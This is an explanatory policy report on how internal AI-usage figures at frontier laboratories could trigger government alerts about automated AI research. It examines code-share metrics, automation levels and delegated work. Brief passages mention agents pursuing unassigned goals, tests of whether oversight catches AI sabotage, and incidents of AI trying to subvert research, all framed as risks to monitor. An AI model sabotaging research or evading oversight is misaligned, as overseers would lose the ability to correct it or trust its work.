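# Internal AI usage at frontier laboratories as a trigger for government alerts about automated AI research

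## What a usage-based alert is

A usage-based alert warns a government that AI systems now do a certain amount of the work of building new AI systems. It is based on internal figures from frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A laboratory reports how much it uses its own AI in its research, and a figure above a preset level triggers the alert.

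The alert warns about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. This automation has already begun, but how much it speeds up AI development is less clear. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, finds that AI automates significant parts of the work, but that laboratories do not systematically report how much of the work is automated or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs.

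### How agents enter AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), breaks AI research into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to test. They design an experiment, which involves writing and debugging code and assembling a dataset. Then they run the experiment. Running a small one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large one occupies many machines at once and needs people to watch for signs of failure and step in. Finally, they analyze the results, which suggest the next ideas.

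An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks with many steps. Agents have advanced furthest in engineering. At a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025, an employee of a frontier laboratory described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains by trial and error. This was far more than he could have built himself. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report on that workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this is an anecdote, but private conversations convinced them that heavy use is real and not just marketing.

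By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting that it used agents in the later stages too. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug a new model's training run and to track patterns throughout training, according to a company statement quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*.

The choice of ideas is harder to judge. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, but this was only one problem and people had chosen it. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

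### Why a government might want warning

One reason is that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities that help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. Chan and colleagues note that automation would also bring forward the benefits of AI, and that defensive tools might arrive before the dangers they counter. But they worry that laws, institutions and retraining programs take years to develop and may not speed up to match.

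Automation could also weaken oversight. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies to delegate most of their software work once agents can do it. Fewer people would then know the code well enough to notice a mistake or an agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. But automation could make oversight easier in other ways, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human staff would not accept.

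Both concerns would matter less if outsiders could watch automation happen, but mostly they can't. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it. Internal deployment (a laboratory's use of its own models inside the company) leaves no comparable public trace, and laboratories often use new models for research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues call this danger strategic surprise, in which research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. There is also unlikely to be one recognizable event for a government to wait for, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues.

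The idea of measuring automation inside the laboratories is a few years old at most. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, urged the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their R&D and how much they relied on AI. By September 2026, some people at the laboratories supported the request. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, co-written by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, calls on policymakers to require companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and how they divide their R&D spending, among other indicators.

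### The four parts of a trigger

To raise an alert, a government needs a trigger as well as reporting. A trigger is a rule that specifies a metric, a level, who must be notified when the metric passes that level, and what happens as a result.

Here is an invented example. When agents consume more than 25% of a laboratory's research compute, averaged over a calendar month, the laboratory must notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, within ten days. CAISI may then send staff to examine how the laboratory supervises those agents. (Research compute is the computing power that a laboratory spends on developing models, as opposed to serving customers.)

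This short rule leaves much open. If an agent launches a large training run, the whole run could count as the agent's consumption, or only the computing power the agent needed to think and write code. This choice could move the figure from well below 25% to well above it. The recipient also matters, because a laboratory may be willing to give an agency a number that it would never show its competitors. The consequence could be anything from a meeting to a limit on further automation, which will affect how hard the laboratory tries to stay under the threshold.

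Most of the work so far has gone into metrics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their own automation, but that neither has proposed a threshold at which those figures would trigger limits.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to set thresholds in advance. If automation crossed one, the government would consider steering people and compute away from automated AI research and toward safety work, defenses and wider use of existing AI. They argue for doing this early partly on political grounds, because people who think runaway acceleration is impossible and people who think it is near can both accept a rule that applies only if it happens. The illustrative thresholds they list concern the pace of capability gains or particular harms, not levels of usage. One such harm is an AI system finding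 a way to break a widely used form of encryption.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Whether it is sensible to include usage in a trigger depends on how usage relates to capability, researcher uplift and R&D speed-up. Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, while usage is how much a laboratory uses the model in its research. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. R&D speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of the laboratory's AI progress, taking compute and other inputs into account.

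Engineers may not use a model that can code, using it may not help them produce more, and producing more may not make AI improve faster. A laboratory may, for example, keep a capable model away from important work because it doesn't trust the model. People may also use a tool that doesn't help them. Toner and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which AI assistance slowed software developers down.

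The last two steps are easier to see with some arithmetic. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time on a project and that agents make this part ten times faster. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the project now needs 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the original time, and the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, then

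overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, from computer science. Even if the agents wrote all the code instantly, researchers' output would rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The laboratory could then truthfully report that AI writes 100% of its code when its researchers' output had less than doubled. The R&D speed-up could be smaller still, because the extra experiments have to share the same chips.

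A usage-based alert can also miss a real acceleration. Chan and colleagues imagine a laboratory that has automated nearly everything but still relies on humans for one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Usage is already high, but progress is still at a human pace. Automating that last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely increasing usage.

Existing thresholds are based on quantities other than usage. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the companies' safety policies, Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D involves compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, which is an R&D speed-up. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a model's impact to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is closer to researcher uplift. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page proposes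 that Congress set up an early warning system based on dangerous capability.

### What experts agree on

The CSET workshop brought together people from frontier laboratories, government, universities and civil society. They broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements to AI build on one another and capabilities grow extremely fast, is possible and warrants preparation now. They also agreed that better indicators would be valuable, but disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is. Toner and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different views of how automation unfolds.

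In one scenario, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work and each improvement helps remove the next obstacle, so the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In a "fizzle" scenario, there is just as much automation, but the research yields too little per unit of input to sustain the process, and capabilities level off. Some people expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit overall progress, as in the arithmetic above. In an "expanding pie" scenario, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central.

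Toner and colleagues doubt that data from the laboratories would settle the dispute between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau. When the share of automated tasks rises, someone who expects an explosion sees a process that will feed on itself. Someone who expects a plateau thinks these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The workshop took place before much of the recent growth in usage, but later evidence has not resolved the dispute either. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests a steeper trend with its recent Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research organization Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

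This limits what a government can learn from a usage-based alert. The same rise in usage would set it off in all four pictures. If the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, the alert may be a false alarm, whereas in an explosion it may leave very little time to act.

Participants also disagreed about whether an AI able to automate AI research would be good at nearly everything else. Some thought it would, while others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, large effects outside the laboratories would lag behind automation inside them, and an alert would give governments more time.

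### Three tests for a metric

A metric for a trigger has to meet three criteria. It should be easy to report, preferably from records the laboratory already keeps and without exposing its secrets. It should resist gaming, so that the laboratory cannot alter the figure without changing its working practices. And it should rise when the R&D speed-up rises and otherwise stay constant.

Few metrics do well on all three. Chan and colleagues rate the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all R&D spending, as highly feasible because companies already keep the accounts. But it also rises when a company pays for a larger training run or when chip prices change, neither of which need involve automation. Asking staff how far AI shaped a major decision comes closer to measuring who is running the research, but the answers are subjective and staff may have reasons to play down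 AI's role.

A company could game almost any figure it collects about itself. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company looking for investors, however, may want to seem further along than it is.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in four groups. Some measure the extent of automation, and others measure AI progress or human oversight.

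| Family | Source of the figures | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests on AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
| Survey-based | Questions to staff | Views on AI use and productivity; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions |
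| Operational | Monitoring of ongoing work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated output; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organizational | Company records and policies | Number and performance of researchers; distribution of compute; capital share; lists of what AI may do without approval |

The list leaves out two of the most obvious candidates for a trigger, the share of code that AI writes and the number of agents at work. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that laboratories track the share of code that AI contributes, along with the number and duration of the experiments that agents run.

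No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues advise using several together. For instance, agents may use more compute inside a company simply because the company is growing, and comparing that compute with the amount used to serve customers helps to distinguish growth from automation. A rise in AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be more alarming if defects in AI-generated work were rising too. A trigger could likewise require two metrics to pass their thresholds at once. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also make the trigger easier to game, since a laboratory would need to hold down only one of the metrics to prevent an alert.

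## The share of code written by AI

The share of code written by AI is the amount of AI-written code divided by all the new code a company produces in a given period. Anthropic and Google have both published such figures. The metric is harder to report than it looks, even though software companies log every change to their code, because the result depends on what a company counts as code, who gets the credit when a person and a model both worked on a line, and which teams are included. At Google, one such choice changed the figure for the same four weeks from 29% to 71%.

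### How a company arrives at the figure

A company can count code at several stages. An engineer or an agent writes code, saves a batch of changes as a "commit" and, usually after a review, merges it into the codebase that colleagues share. A lot of code is never merged. Researchers write scripts to plot a result or convert a file, run them once and throw them away. Agents make such scripts very easy to produce, so people produce more of them, and counting them raises the AI share. Merged lines are easier to audit because they stay on record, but they leave out some of the work that matters for AI research, since an experiment may run on code that nobody ever merges.

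Google has measured the share of code written by AI at the earliest stage, as engineers write in the editor. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divides the characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and typed characters, which leaves out pasted text. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) includes pasted text in the denominator, except for very large pastes. For four weeks in March 2025, it reports an AI share of 28.7% with pasted text and 70.6% without it. These two figures imply that engineers pasted about 59% of the characters and typed only 12%. Both measures are reasonable, since pasted code is mostly not new but a person did decide to put it there.

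The share can also rise without any improvement in the model. Google's engineers changed how their code-completion tool stored and reused earlier predictions, so suggestions appeared faster and stayed consistent as people typed. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that this raised the AI share by 41% in relative terms.

Editing makes attribution harder. Suppose an engineer accepts a suggestion of 100 characters, deletes 60 of them and types 60 new ones. Google's formula gives an AI share of 100/160, or about 63%, although AI wrote only 40 of the 100 characters that remain. A company could instead count the AI-written code that remains after editing. Google tracks how many AI-written lines are still unedited after 14 days, according to Head Topics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*.

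Counting accepted suggestions works even less well for agents, because they change files directly and there may be no suggestion to accept. The company instead needs to label the code that agents write. In Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, an agent can name itself as co-author in the commit message. But this label covers the whole commit, including any lines that the engineer rewrote, and it is lost if someone copies the code into a new commit.

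A labelling standard good enough for a trigger would have to classify code line by line. It would need rules for AI-written lines that a person edits and human-written lines that an agent edits. It would also need a separate category for code from conventional generators, the non-AI programs that have produced repetitive code for decades. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share of AI-written code based on an attribution process that the company admits has gaps, but does not explain how the process treats edited lines.

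The measured share also depends on which teams are counted. If AI writes 90% of the code on teams that produce a quarter of a laboratory's code, and 50% across the whole company, then it writes about 37% on the remaining teams. If the 90% teams build internal websites and the others write the training code, the company average overstates how much of the research code AI writes. The problem is larger at Google, where a company-wide figure includes many engineers who don't work on building AI models. An alert about AI R&D automation should use only the share for teams that build those models.

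### The published figures

Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. The attribution process misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include automatically generated code as well as code written by people. If automatically generated code made up 11 of every 100 merged lines, Claude's 80 lines would be about 90% of the code written by Claude and people. Anthropic has not said how much of the merged code is automatically generated.

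The two figures are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the broader estimate in its headline, but the article gives both figures and explains the difference.

Google's public figures start earlier, in October 2024, when AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). The share reached 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

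These three numbers may not measure the same thing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the 75% as code that AI generated and engineers approved, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). His description doesn't specify whether pasted text counts, or how Google counts a suggestion that an engineer rewrites before approving it. Google's engineers measured 28.7% in March 2025, close to the roughly 30% that Kanchwala gives for that year, so the public number may have included pasted text then. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Pichai was describing engineers who supervise teams of agents. A formula based on accepted suggestions would have missed much of what those agents wrote, so Google has probably changed its method.

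A newer figure covers Google DeepMind alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, puts the AI share of DeepMind's production code at over 75%, according to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind's production code is a better denominator for an alert than all of Google's.

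In the same month, Pichai called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. If influence were the test, the share would be close to 100% and would stay there. Pichai pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer of them. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI, or whether it will last.

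### The dispute over the 90% forecast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. That autumn, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Several news articles left out this qualification.

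Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). It concluded that the forecast had probably failed, even when read generously as a claim about Anthropic alone and not the whole software industry. A minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged lines, but the company-wide average was more like 50%. When all useful code was counted, including throwaway scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though Redwood thought this was hard to measure.

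These estimates come from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't check them, but they show how unreliable casual statements about the metric can be. A month before the Benioff interview, Amodei had put the share at "70, 80, 90%", and an Anthropic employee at a conference had claimed 90%. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. It asked Anthropic to publish a formal document giving a precise figure and explaining what it included.

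Redwood also thought 90% would be less impressive than it sounds. It guessed that engineers at a laboratory at that level would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code, which raises the AI share far more than useful output. Staff at an AI company may also use AI as much as they can to learn its limits and test their own product, which raises the share further. Nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up, but Redwood still considered merged lines worth tracking because they carry some information and are easier to measure than the speed-up itself.

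One reader objected that merged code has to pass review. If AI wrote 90% of it and productivity had less than doubled, the quality of the code Anthropic merged must have fallen a long way, which the reader doubted. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that most of the extra code is bad, but sound code can still have little value. An engineer may merge a well-made dashboard that nobody would have bothered to build by hand, and its lines count the same as lines of essential code.

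Anthropic has since resolved part of the dispute by publishing the kind of figure Redwood asked for. The figure has a unit and some caveats, but it appeared in a report on Anthropic's website without a full method. Redwood had expected a reasonable version of Amodei's forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after he made it. At 14 months, the measured share of merged code written by AI was above 80%, and whether it had reached 90% depends on the generated and unattributed lines.

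Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's code has also improved, from somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 to roughly as good by mid-2026, though its staff don't all agree. Redwood's objection to inferring a speed-up from the share of code written by AI still applies, and Anthropic itself says that its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

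### Why the share stops moving

Even a perfectly measured share would become less informative as automation advanced, because it can't go above 100%. Let s be the AI share, and assume for now that people wrote everything else. Then

AI lines per human line = s / (1 − s).

When AI writes 80% of the code, it writes 4 lines for every line people write. At 90% it writes 9, and at 99% it writes 99. The last column of this table shows the new share if AI output doubles while people write as much as before.

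| AI share of code | AI lines per human line | Share after AI output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 86% |
| 80% | 4 | 89% |
| 90% | 9 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | 99.5% |

When the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines doubles, the AI share of code rises by 17 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only half a point if it starts at 99%. Suppose that a laboratory starts at 80% and the ratio doubles every three months. After a year the ratio has grown sixteenfold, from 4 to 64, but the share has risen only to 98.5%. On a chart of the share, automation would look as if it were levelling off.

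The AI-written share of Google's code rose in equal steps, from 25% to 50% to 75%. By the same arithmetic, if the three figures are comparable, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code tripled at each step. The first tripling took about a year and the second took roughly half that.

A government could ask for the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines instead of the share. That would fix the scale, but when the share is near 100%, a small error in it would produce a large error in the ratio. If a laboratory reports 99% and may be off by half a percentage point in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 66 to 199 AI lines per human line. At 50%, the same error would hardly change the ratio.

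Code produced by ordinary, non-AI generators can also limit how high the AI share can go. If these generators produce 8% of a laboratory's merged lines and those lines count toward the total, the AI share can't exceed 92%. An alert set at 95% would then never go off, even if people stopped writing code altogether.

The ratio can also rise because people write less. If an engineer who used to write 20 lines for every 80 from an agent starts spending half that coding time in meetings, the ratio doubles from 4 to 8, even though the agent produces no more code. A laboratory would therefore do better to report the underlying counts: lines from AI, from people and from code generators, along with the lines it cannot attribute.

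### When an alert would have gone off

If a rule had required laboratories to notify a government when AI wrote 50% of their merged code, Anthropic would have had to do so by about October 2025, by Redwood's estimate. Google's public figures suggest a similar date for the company as a whole, but they are too rough to identify the month. Its chief financial officer still put the share at approximately 50% on February 4, 2026, according to Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026), and Pichai said 75% in April. Either the share rose by half in two months, or at least one of these statements was out of date or used a different method. Under Google's older formula, which leaves out pasted text, the rule would have triggered an alert by March 2025.

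That warning would have been useful, because a government would have learned in autumn 2025 that agents were writing about half of the new code at a leading laboratory, about eight months before Anthropic published a measured figure. However, the warning would not have shown whether research was moving faster.

An alert at 90% would have been much harder to interpret. If the share included scripts, the alert might have gone off at Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic's published figure for merged code was still "more than 80%" seven months later. At Google DeepMind, where the last reported share is over 75%, the alert might not have gone off. A government comparing the two companies could conclude that Anthropic had automated far more of its research, even though part of the gap might come from what each company counts.

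A 90% alert would also have added little to the earlier one, because the government already knew that agents were writing most of the code. It would have left almost no room on the scale for a further warning. A threshold of around 50% is more useful because it can signal when to start collecting more detailed figures. DeepMind already has one such figure, the share of code changes that its engineers hand over entirely to an agent. This share grew from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September, so it still has plenty of room to rise.

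## Separating assisted work from delegated work

In AI-assisted work, a person directs the steps and AI does parts of the task. In delegated work, AI does most of the task from a general instruction, and a person supervises or only checks the result. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but engineers hand only about one code change in eight entirely to an agent. Unless those changes are unusually large, most of the AI-written code comes from assisted work.

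The difference matters for an alert because assisted work needs a person's attention throughout, which limits how fast a laboratory can expand it. One person can supervise many delegated tasks at once, but sees less of how the agents do each one.

A usage total doesn't show how much work was assisted and how much was delegated. Suppose one engineer accepts 200 autocomplete suggestions in a day, while another gives an agent a single task that takes all day. If the laboratory counts each use of AI, assisted work makes up 200 of the 201 uses, or more than 99%. If it counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the delegated task probably accounts for nearly all of them. The total can also grow without any change in delegation, for instance because a new model writes longer answers.

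OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use agents, found that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. A researcher could use $600 of AI in a long exchange with an agent, correcting it every few minutes, or by leaving an agent to work alone overnight. To tell these two uses apart, a government would need to know which tasks the agents do and how closely people direct them.

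### Epoch AI's task list and levels

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to record both assisted and delegated work. The paper is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, which economists use to track automation. O\*NET's tasks for computer scientists are too broad to be much use here. One of them, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

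Epoch's list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories:

- **Decide:** choose which projects to start or continue, and where to put resources.
- **Design:** come up with research ideas and write engineering specifications.
- **Build:** write code and assemble datasets.
- **Run:** carry out training runs and tests, maintain the hardware and serve models to users.
- **Analyze:** interpret experiments, study models and their deployment, and follow outside research.
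- **Communicate:** share findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Epoch split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Under "Run", for example, it lists watching a training run for problems separately from keeping a large cluster healthy. If a laboratory reported on "running experiments" as one task, it might conceal that agents had taken over the monitoring but had barely started on cluster maintenance.

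Epoch then rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Anthropic calls these ratings AL0 to AL5, short for "automation level". The examples in this table are invented, and all involve finding out why a training run has become unstable.

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone. |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
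| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | An agent plots the measurements that the engineer requests, and she checks each plot. |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction | The agent tests one possible cause at a time, and the engineer decides what it should try next. |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks for a stable run. The agent finds the fault and writes a repair, which she approves. |
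| AL5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the instability, repairs the fault and restarts the run. |

Delegated work starts at AL4. The line between AL3 and AL4 is blurry, because an engineer who corrects an agent three times in a day could be directing it closely or merely supervising it. Epoch acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. For example, agents may not need to write each other memos, so memo writing could disappear as a task without any AI having learned to do it well.

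### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic used Epoch's levels to rate its internal work. The result is the R&D Automation Index, one of several measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured automation in its model-development work. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, which included Slack messages and other internal documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

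Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August, Claude was working at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none of the measured work had reached AL5, so at least 64% must have been at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

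To turn ratings into a share of all work, Anthropic also had to decide how much each task or category counted, but Raj's account doesn't include the method. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would mean that Claude led about 98 of them. If Anthropic weighted them by the number of sampled tasks, 26% would mean that Claude led categories containing about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks. The two sets of categories could cover quite different parts of the company's research.

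The AL4 share is a more useful trigger than the share at AL3 or above, which has little room left to rise. A threshold of 25% at AL4 would have triggered an alert about Anthropic by August, although the company did not publish the figure until September 17. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

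The index is sensitive to where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because so much of the work is graded AL3. If a slightly more lenient grader moved one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the AL4 share would rise from 26% to about 32%. A new version of the grading model could cause this rise even if nobody at the company changed how they worked.

The share may also jump if the grader gives a single level to a whole category. Suppose agents lead 45% of the tasks in each of 50 categories, and a category counts as AL4 once agents lead most of its tasks. If the figure rises to 55%, all 50 categories move to AL4, although agents have taken over only another tenth of the tasks. This could make automation look more sudden than it is, so it would help to also report the distribution of levels within each category.

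Claude may also misjudge its own role. Work records may show that Claude fixed a bug but omit the ten corrections an engineer typed along the way, which would make the rating too high. Staff may also delegate routine work without mentioning it, which would make the rating too low. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

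A company can check some of these judgments against automatic logs. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic had a model read session transcripts and classify each session by purpose. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the model labeled as creating or modifying code. This tested whether the model could recognize the type of work, which is easier than judging whether the person or the agent led it. Anthropic could test the automation levels by comparing them with logs of how often people gave an agent new instructions, and with staff ratings of a random sample of their own tasks.

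Even if the ratings are right, they don't show whether Claude leads the most important work. METR examined this from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary on Globaia's website, it found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet do major work by itself on the most crucial parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with the index, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work but very little of the most important work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily look into this further.

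### OpenAI's evidence

Anthropic adopted Epoch's levels, and OpenAI adopted Epoch's task list. OpenAI sorted its researchers' coding-agent tokens by type of work. In January 2026, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the agents' output.

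The planning share is hard to interpret because a decision takes few tokens to write down. Suppose an agent chooses the next experiment in a 1,000-token note and then writes 200,000 tokens of code to carry it out. Planning is about 0.5% of its output, even though the agent made the decision. The planning share could therefore stay tiny even after people stopped choosing the experiments. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

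Technical help is also hard to place on Epoch's scale. Researchers at OpenAI used to take broken experiments to colleagues, but posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours. When a researcher asks an agent about an error and then fixes it herself, the agent has assisted with her task but taken over one that the support team used to do from start to finish. The same conversation could count as AL2 or AL4, depending on whose task the laboratory is rating.

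OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

This is better evidence about delegation than a token count, but it leaves out failures. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of such tasks and need help with 55% of their successes. They then succeed without help on only about 32% of all the tasks (0.70 × 0.45). OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include much of the open-ended research.

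The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. As researchers trust agents more, they may give them harder tasks that take the same amount of human time. The success rate could then level off while the agents keep improving.

Work can count as delegated even if a person intervened. At AL4, a person can still correct the agent and approve its output, so a six-hour task with one correction could count as delegated, but not one with a new instruction every ten minutes. For an alert, a laboratory should report how many interventions each task needed, not just whether there were any.

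OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition would make a poor trigger on its own because it could fit AL3 or AL4, depending on how much direction the system needs, and it doesn't specify how much of the laboratory's work the system must do.

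### How the weights change the result

Even if everyone agrees on the level of every task at a laboratory, the share of delegated work still depends on how much weight each task is given. In this invented laboratory, agents lead two kinds of work and people direct the other two. "Hours" means the time people would need to do the work without AI. Researchers have also rated how important each kind of work is to the laboratory's progress.

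| Kind of work | Level | Share of hours | Share of tokens | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | AL4 | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Fixing internal tools | AL4 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Writing experiment code | AL3 | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| Choosing and designing experiments | AL2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| **Total delegated** | | **25%** | **40%** | **15%** |

The laboratory could truthfully report that it delegates 15%, 25% or 40% of its research, depending on how it weights the work. If a government set the threshold at 30% without specifying the weighting, the laboratory could choose whether to trigger the alert.

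Weighting by tokens exaggerates delegation here because agents that monitor a run use many tokens reading logs. Weighting by importance best fits the purpose of an alert, but the weights are a matter of opinion, and researchers may overrate the work they still do themselves. Weighting by the hours of human labor that the delegated work would otherwise need is a reasonable compromise, although someone has to estimate those hours.

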